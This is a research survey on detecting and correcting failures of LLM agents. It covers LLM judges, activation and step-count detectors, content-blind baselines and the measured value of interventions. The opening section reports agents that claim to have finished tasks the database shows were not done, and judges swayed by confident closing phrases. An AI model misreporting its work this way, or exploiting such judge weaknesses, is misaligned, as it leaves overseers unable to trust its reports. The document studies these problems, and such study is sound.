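Developers often ask a language model whether an agent's run succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested this on τ²-bench's simulated customer-service tasks, using runs by agents from eight model families. The judges had to distinguish real successes from false ones, in which the agent claims to have finished but the database shows otherwise. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each, and also gave judges the benchmark's full task specification. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65.

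A classifier based on word counts scored 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, whether or not the runs had succeeded.

The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on labelled runs and the judges weren't. Keyword rules were also used to identify the false successes, which could favor a classifier that counts words. But hiding the 30 words most closely tied to those rules lowered the classifier's AUROC by only 0.001 in one test. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

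How much labelled examples matter is visible in work by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*. Their detectors had to assign an agent's next action to a category, such as a repeated action or an unmet precondition, before the agent executed it. These are the accuracies on runs by GPT-4o-mini:

| Detector | ALFWorld | TravelPlanner |
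|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier based on word counts | 58.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 32.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o with similar past examples | 55.2% | 79.9% |

GPT-4o's 4.2% is well below random guessing among half a dozen categories. It probably interpreted the categories differently from the people who defined them, since past examples removed most of the gap. Naagarajan and Streif's judge improved in the same way once it was given the label's meaning. The classifier's 93.4% also calls for caution, because always naming the most common category would score highly too if that category dominates the TravelPlanner data. The study's table doesn't include this baseline.

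### What counting steps can achieve

Naagarajan and Streif measured how closely a rule can match a detector's performance without reading the run. They recorded 660 runs by a small Llama model in simulated airline and retail customer service, and 596 of those runs failed.

Their own detector uses the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next token. It records d = 4,096 of them just before each action. From 64 successful runs, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The score of a step with activations h is

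z = √((1/d) Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²)

This is roughly how many standard deviations the step is from a normal one. The run gets the score of its most unusual step. The method needs no labelled failures, but it does need successful runs and access to the model's internals. These are the AUROCs for detecting failed runs:

| Detector | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
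| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Distance in internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The activation detector's AUROC of 0.787 is only 0.071 higher than step count's, and almost all of that lead comes from retail tasks. On airline tasks, the lead is 0.014. The overall 95% intervals overlap, at 0.708 to 0.857 for activations and 0.652 to 0.777 for step count. Naagarajan and Streif planned in advance to compare the detector with transcript length and a text-based score, but not with step count. When they statistically removed the effect of transcript length, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.679, which is still better than chance.

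Step count has an advantage in this comparison that it would lose in live use, because the total is known only when the run ends. A monitor that has to warn before a payment could use only the number of steps taken so far.

The judge's 0.433 comes from one model, Mistral-Small-24B, with one prompt. It called 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers used the probability behind each verdict as its score. The transcript also may not have shown whether a run succeeded. Success depended on the final state of the database, which the judge couldn't inspect, and some successful runs ended with the same polite handover to a human as failed ones. Together with Advani's broader test, this result is a reason to check a judge on labelled runs before relying on it, but it isn't evidence that judges can't work.

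Text-based detectors can also depend on factors outside the agent. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the GPT-4o model that played the customer with an open model, the AUROC of their text-based score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activation detector hardly changed.

They didn't test perplexity, so it is unknown whether it would beat step count's 0.716 on this data.

### Gain over a rule that reads nothing

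Simple rules do even better when the task is to locate the failure. In three sets of runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of these agents failed by giving up, and the step labeled as the failure is then usually the last one. In the 88% set, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one step, so any rule would get them right.

The rule stops being useful on failures that have a point of no return, which replay confirmed in only 66 of the 596. In a separate group of 38 confirmed cases, the best rule based on position was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

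Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting the gain over the best content-blind rule, meaning a rule that uses only the number of steps:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best content-blind rule

Their rules always name the first, the middle or the last step. To avoid crediting a rule for luck, they choose the best one on half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. The example below leaves out this step to keep the arithmetic simple. It uses the 34 airline failures and 126 of the failure logs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues labelled:

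| Runs | Method | Correct | Best content-blind rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Most unusual internal activations | 18 of 34 (53%) | Last step: 30 of 34 (88%) | −35 points |
| Failure logs | RAFFLES, a system for locating failures | 65 of 126 (52%) | First step: 20 of 126 (16%) | +36 points |
| Failure logs | Best method in Zhang, Yin and colleagues' paper | 32 of 126 (25%) | First step: 20 of 126 (16%) | +10 points |

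The first two methods have almost the same accuracy, but one does far worse than a rule that ignores the content and the other does far better. The third method's gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1 to +19 points.

The result also depends on which simple rules the methods are compared with. Always naming the second step is right in 26% of the failure logs. Compared with that rule, the third method shows no gain, and the gain for RAFFLES falls to about 26 points. A Reflexion critique converted into a step number needs the same check, because one that usually names the last step could score 88% on the airline runs without explaining any of the failures.

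### Why one run is not enough

Even a well-designed comparison can pick the wrong winner if each method runs only once. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran ten reasoning strategies 30 times each on six kinds of tasks, including math, code and questions from HotpotQA. All the strategies used the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Run noise in this table measures how much a strategy's results vary between repeated runs:

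| Strategy | Average score | 95% interval | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.304 | 0.29–0.31 | 4.1 |
| Reflexion | 0.312 | 0.30–0.32 | 4.4 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 0.095 | 0.09–0.10 | 1.8 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 0.415 | 0.40–0.42 | 1.4 |

Reflexion's results varied about three times as much as those of breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, and its average was barely above that of ReAct, the plain agent loop. Comparing single runs of Reflexion and ReAct could easily reverse their order. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat the next-best in only 77% of paired runs. Taking the majority result of three independent pairs would identify the better strategy about 87% of the time.

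"Tree of Thoughts" is also too vague a name for a baseline, because the breadth-first version ranked second among the ten strategies and the depth-first version ranked last. A paper that uses only the depth-first version as its baseline could make almost any new method look good.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, didn't remove the variation. In several cases the results varied more than with random sampling.

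Potatmitis and colleagues measured task scores, so their figures don't show how much alarms would vary if the methods were repeated. Tree search and self-critique would probably vary, because they generate new text each time and may reach a different verdict. Recomputing perplexity for the same run gives the same value, because it uses the probabilities recorded when the agent wrote its words. A fair test would record the agent's runs once, apply all three methods to them, then repeat tree search and self-critique and report how much their verdicts vary.

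### The three methods side by side

The numbers of calls for Tree of Thoughts come from the earlier cost calculation for the six-step booking.

| | Perplexity | Tree of Thoughts | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The probabilities of the words the agent wrote | The run so far and several possible next steps | The whole failed attempt, or the run so far if a developer moves the review forward |
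| Access needed | The agent's token probabilities | The text of the run and a model to score steps; a copy of the environment if the search tries actions out | The text of the run; the original method also needs a signal that the attempt failed |
| Extra model calls for the booking | None | 60 to check each step against alternatives, 240 for a full search | One per review, plus a complete new attempt in the original method |
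| When the alarm comes | Before the action executes | Before the action if the evaluator scores proposals, afterwards if the search executes them first | After the attempt in the original method; before the action with an earlier review |
| Typical miss | A mistake the agent makes confidently | A mistake that all the alternatives share or the evaluator overlooks | A mistake that leaves no visible sign of failure or that the reviewer also believes |

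## When acting on an alarm improves the result

A monitor can detect errors well and still leave the success rate unchanged, or lower it. A correct alarm doesn't help if the agent can no longer recover, and correcting the agent after a false alarm can disrupt a run that was going well.

Suppose that 70 of 100 runs would succeed without any intervention. A monitor flags 20 of the failing runs and 14 of the sound ones, and the agent receives a correction in every flagged run:

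| | Flagged | Effect of the correction | Final successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 failing runs | 20 | 5 rescued | 5 |
| 70 sound runs | 14 | 5 broken | 65 |
| Total | 34 | No net change | 70 |

The monitor has a recall of 67% and a precision of 59%, yet the agent still succeeds 70 times despite 34 corrections. Better detection or better corrections would help. If the same alarms led to 10 rescues instead of 5, the agent would succeed 75 times.

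### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn this arithmetic into a rule. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it breaks. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In the example, r is 5/30 and d is 5/70, so the threshold is 30%, exactly the failure rate. With the same r and d, an agent that failed half the time would gain about 5 points. This is the earlier condition for self-review in another form.

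To test the rule, they trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it gave failure a probability above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per run. They tried both methods with and without calibrating the critic, and these are the best results of the four variants:

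| Agent | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, best variant | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On HotpotQA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax's score by more than 25 points. For the score to fall that far, the system must have interrupted roughly 40% or more of the runs that would have succeeded. An AUROC of 0.94 is compatible with this, because it doesn't measure how many sound runs will trigger at least one alarm. The test data also came from only 21 tasks.

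In one comparison with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the agent solved 51% of the questions when the critic's alarms triggered the interventions and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random, so the critic's timing made little difference. On this benchmark, all the interventions that made the agent fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly came in the first two steps. After an undo, the agent often abandoned its correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms.

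ALFWorld was different because the agents nearly always failed, so there were few successful runs to disrupt. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56% for Qwen3-8B, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent's failure rate was about 89%, so the rule correctly predicted a gain. They recommend running such a pilot before switching on any intervention. But their pilot contained few successful runs, so the 56% is a rough estimate. Luck also affects both rates, since an agent that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail on a second try even without an intervention. To separate luck from the effect of the correction, a pilot would need a placebo like the one in Canale and Soulis's replays.

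Even with perfect knowledge of which HotpotQA runs were going to fail, undoing actions would have gained only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, but an agent can't do this when the task involves an irreversible action, such as buying a ticket.

### The value of intervening

In the booking example, the run is heading for failure both just before and just after the payment. Sending the agent back to the fare page would solve the problem only before the payment, yet a good failure score would be high at both moments and higher afterwards.

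Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the value of an intervention as the difference between two expected results:

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

Here h is the run so far, and each Q is the expected final result minus costs. Suppose that a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0 and a correction costs 0.05. If the agent has a 10% chance of success before the payment, and a correction would raise it to 80%, the correction is worth 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.65. After the payment, the correction no longer changes the chance of success, so its value is −0.05. A failure score estimates only what happens if the agent continues, so it isn't enough to calculate the value of a correction.

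One study rewound ALFWorld runs and, from the same point, tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. It then compared monitors that differed only in what they were trained to predict. Regret was the average shortfall from the option that turned out best. It was 0.513 for a monitor trained to predict failure and 0.094 for one trained to predict the result of intervening. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting 48% of the time.

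Calibration can't fix this, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Calibrating one confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change its regret.

The expert in that experiment was an idealized one. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over from agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Rule for handing over | Runs handed over | Tasks solved |
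|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Predicted results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The second rule solved more tasks with fewer handovers. But GPT-5.4 seems to have done badly in this setup, since GPT-5.2 alone solved 78.3% of ALFWorld tasks in ReDAct. The result may therefore not apply to handovers that work better. The best rule also scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start, on a scale that counted a failure as −1 and quitting as 0.

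The advantage also depends on having a correction that works. When the correction was just the agent's own model checking its answer again, training on the results of intervening reduced regret by only 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA reduction could be due to chance.

### Reflecting when the agent reports doubt

Many systems skip this comparison and intervene whenever the agent is uncertain. ReDAct calls a stronger model when uncertainty is high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the agent writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of its doubts at each step, and all three stay in its context. If the confidence is below a threshold, normally 0.85, the agent reconsiders the action before executing it, using its explanation as a guide.

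It does this three times in parallel. Each candidate action a then gets the score

S(a) = (1/3) × (sum of the confidences of the attempts that chose a)

If two of three attempts choose Flex with confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, and the third chooses Basic with 0.95, Flex scores 0.57 and Basic 0.32, because the score depends on how many attempts agree as well as on their confidence.

The researchers compared the system with other methods on 140 tasks from each of two benchmarks:

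| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Reflexion, third attempt | 67.9% | 30.7% |
| Majority vote over six samples per step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in context, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Full system | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Selective reflection did better than reflection at every step. But the full system also samples three alternatives when it reflects, and none of these baselines does the same at random steps, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed.

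The paper reports that the system corrected 14.3% of the plain agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures match the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld only if they are shares of all 140 tasks, which would mean 20 failures corrected and 5 successes lost. In Vasudev and colleagues' terms, r (the share of failures corrected) is then 39% and d (the share of successes lost) is about 6%. At those rates, this kind of reflection would raise the success rate whenever the plain agent fails on more than roughly 13% of tasks, and here it failed on 36%.

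Reflection can also suppress a correct alarm. It raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, so the agent sometimes became more confident in a bad plan. In the booking example, the agent would not have reflected if it had stated a confidence of 0.95 in Basic.

### Branching where entropy jumps

GUARD uses token entropy instead of stated confidence as its alarm, and responds with a short search instead of reflection. It works within a model's written reasoning, where trying an alternative has no side effects. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues designed it after studying where a small reasoning model went wrong on competition math (*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the reasoning, and entropy tended to jump at those points. In over 20% of the failures, at least one new continuation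 from the last correct step reached the right answer.

The system follows four rules:

1. At the start of a new paragraph, it compares the entropy of the next token with the entropy of all earlier tokens. If the new value is in the top 10%, it branches.
2. The model writes three continuations of up to 200 tokens. One is its normal continuation, one starts with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:".
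3. The system keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.
4. In the last fifth of the token budget, it stops branching. If the model writes "Wait", the system ends the reasoning so that the model has to answer.

These are the average scores over eight sets of math, science and coding problems:

| Model size | Plain model | Reflexion | Tree of Thoughts | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 36.2% | 43.8% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
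| 7 billion | 51.3% | 58.2% | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| 32 billion | 61.8% | 68.9% | 62.7% | 71.3% |

With the 7B model, GUARD generated about 6,700 tokens per problem, compared with 8,600 for Reflexion and 14,900 for Tree of Thoughts. Reflexion had an unfair advantage because it received feedback from a program whenever its answer was wrong. Zhu and colleagues put Tree of Thoughts at a disadvantage by using its depth-first version, which came last among the ten strategies that Potatmitis and colleagues compared.

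Branching at uncertain moments gained the 7B model little without the fourth rule. Removing that rule lowered its score from 59.8% to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the plain model. Each problem had a limit of 10,000 tokens, so part of the rule's benefit may come from making the model answer in time rather than from correcting its mistakes. The third rule can also select a confident mistake over a less confident but correct continuation, because the mistake has lower entropy.

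### When high uncertainty means that extra computation hurts

GUARD and Wei and colleagues' entropy-guided branching on SLATE both assume that high entropy marks the places where more computation will help. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested this assumption in six environments with three small models. At random steps, they compared the action the agent would have taken with one chosen after extra computation, such as trying out several actions, and measured which led to the better result. These are the correlations between entropy and the benefit of the extra computation in four of the environments:

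| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions with search) | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| WebShop (shopping) | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |

A positive number means that extra computation helped more when the agent was uncertain. On FEVER, this was true of Llama but not of Phi. A developer who tuned a threshold on one model and then switched to the other would use the extra computation in the wrong cases.

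Li, Huang and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two kinds of uncertain state. Sometimes the agent has several workable options, and trying them out shows which is best. At other times it lacks the information for a good decision, and further attempts lack the same information. In the booking example, an agent that has read the rules for two refundable fares can benefit from comparing them. If it hasn't opened the fare rules, comparing its guesses won't help, and it should read the page first.

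In a simplified version of their model, entropy and benefit have a correlation of +β in states with workable options and −α in states with missing information. If a share q of the states lack information, the overall correlation is roughly

ρ ≈ β − (α + β)q

When α and β are both 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 if a quarter of the states lack information and −0.2 if three quarters do. The share of states that lack information depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may be able to recall a fact that another has to look up.

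An experiment on HotpotQA supports only part of this explanation. Putting the relevant evidence into the prompt raised the correlation from −0.041 to +0.311, as predicted. Restricting the available evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it rose to +0.119.

DIAL learns from data whether a feature such as entropy makes extra computation more or less likely to help. It first collects examples by triggering the computation at random, so that the choice of steps doesn't depend on any assumption about uncertainty. It then fits a simple formula that predicts from entropy, step number and other features whether the computation will help, with a positive or negative weight on each feature for that model and task. DIAL had the highest success rate, sometimes tied, in 16 of 18 combinations of model and environment. On HotpotQA, the trigger from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* did about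 as well as DIAL with Qwen (95.0% against 95.2%) but much worse with Phi (31.2% against 92.3%).

To see how much the direction matters, they reversed every weight in DIAL's formula with Qwen3-4B:

| Environment | Learned weights | Reversed weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 95.2% | 58.2% | −37.0 |
| FEVER | 49.8% | 13.0% | −36.8 |
| WebShop | 43.8% | 20.6% | −23.2 |

In the other three environments, the loss was less than 3 points. Reversing all the weights is a worst case, and a developer who gets only the direction of entropy wrong would probably lose less. Step number was the most informative feature in most environments, as in several earlier comparisons.

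The high success rates have another explanation besides good timing. Li, Duan and colleagues point out that DIAL uses its extra computation to rank candidate actions with the environment's own scoring function. An agent shopping on a real website has no such function for ranking purchases.

### Trying a correction at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues, whose rankings of uncertainty scores appear in the previous section, made the most thorough measurement of when corrections help. They started with 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. At every step except the last, they inserted each of four corrections separately and let the agent finish the task, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

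| Correction | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Reflection | A review of its current state against the goal, written by its own model |
| Critic | A critique and a better next action, after a check in a copy of the environment |
| Stronger model | The next action, written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Memory-based guidance | Advice from its own model, which has read a list of the agent's typical mistakes |

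Uncertainty helped to identify failing runs in AppWorld, where a classifier using 14 uncertainty scores had an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. The classifier used complete runs, so a live monitor would have less information. False alarms were harmful, because correcting a successful run at a random step lowered its score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

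None of the scores reliably predicted where a correction would help. Within failed runs, the researchers measured the rank correlation between each step's uncertainty and the benefit of memory-based guidance at that step. P(True) had the highest typical correlation, at only 0.15, and every score had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs. Still, the step P(True) ranked first was the best place to intervene more often than a random step was, for all four corrections and both agents. P(True) was worse than chance at detecting failed runs with Qwen, though, with an AUROC of only 0.44.

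A correction usually helped most at a step other than the first mistake. In runs that a correction could rescue, the most helpful corrections came around the middle, while the first step judged wrong tended to be in the last third. One likely reason is that advice works better before the agent commits to a mistake. For example, a reminder at step 2 of the booking to compare the fare rules could prevent the error at step 3.

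The corrections also worked best at different steps. To some extent they could rescue the same runs, but the step rankings for different corrections had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. A monitor tuned for one correction may therefore pick the wrong steps for another.

### A monitor that learns from the results of corrections

Li, Duan and colleagues used these data to train a monitor called VoS ("value of steering"). For each step, it uses all 14 uncertainty scores and the step number to estimate how much memory-based guidance would change the final result. If it can review a finished run, it goes back to the step with the highest estimate, as long as that estimate reaches a threshold. In a live run, it intervenes at the first step whose estimate reaches the threshold.

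The developer sets the threshold to limit false alarms on successful runs. They take the highest estimate from each successful training run. With a limit of 10%, the threshold is the value that only 10% of these estimates exceed. The system tries limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and keeps the one that gives the best results on the training runs. The method doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold on new runs.

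They compared VoS with a trigger based on perplexity, which handed one step to the stronger model as in ReDAct:

| Agent and task | No correction | Perplexity, live | VoS, live | VoS, after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AppWorld | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen, AppWorld | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
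| Gemma, WebShop | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The figures are success rates in percent, except in WebShop, where they show how well the purchase matched the request. VoS improved the result in all 12 cases, by 7.8 points on average. Without the two cases of Qwen on ALFWorld, the average is 4.9 points. Including its after-the-run results, the perplexity trigger gained 3.2 points on average, or 0.9 without Qwen on ALFWorld. Correcting every run was risky, since it lowered Qwen's success rate on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

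Part of the gain comes from getting a second chance. For Gemma on ALFWorld, reviewing finished runs gained 10.7 points, but this fell to 5.0 after subtracting the effect of restarting at the same step without advice. The same adjustment eliminated Qwen's small gain in live use on AppWorld. After the adjustment, VoS still ranked first among the six methods in 10 of the 12 cases.

Training a monitor on the measured effects of corrections improved its results on finished runs. With Gemma on AppWorld, this monitor reached 73.4%, compared with 71.6% when it was trained to identify wrong steps and 69.3% when it was trained to predict failure. In live use, the three versions were within about a point of each other.

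Collecting the training data took about 44 continuations for every original run, and a new agent, task or correction requires new data. Fewer continuations may be enough. In a separate ALFWorld test, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of their monitor's gain with a quarter of the extra continuations, by choosing the most uncertain cases. VoS also needs token probabilities, which rules out many closed models. Stated confidence was a poor substitute, because Gemma's was 1.0 at 86% of its steps.

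### Whether stronger agents change the picture

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models. The agents had 4 to 8 billion parameters in the DIAL tests and about 30 billion in the VoS tests. Vasudev and colleagues included two much larger open models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and found no sign that larger agents handle interruptions better. GLM handled them fairly well, but MiniMax had the largest losses of all.

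*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports the broadest tests on commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its method outperformed the plain agent across the models tested, and the researchers found stated confidence more informative in strong models than in those with fewer than 7 billion parameters. But those two commercial models are now well behind the frontier. Canale and Soulis's live test of the newer GPT-6.1 Sol covered only tasks that the agents had repeatedly failed, so it gives an idea of r but not d.

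Acting on alarms could be more or less useful with a stronger agent. The agent fails less often, so there are fewer failing runs to rescue and more successful ones to disrupt. But it may also be better at ignoring bad advice, which would reduce the damage from false alarms.

The choice of correction also matters, as PreFlect's rewrites showed. For the flight booking, the system could pause before the payment and ask the user whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. A false alarm would then take a few seconds of the user's time and would rarely ruin a good booking. With d close to zero, even a mediocre detector could be worth using, as long as the system doesn't ask so often that the user starts approving everything without reading.
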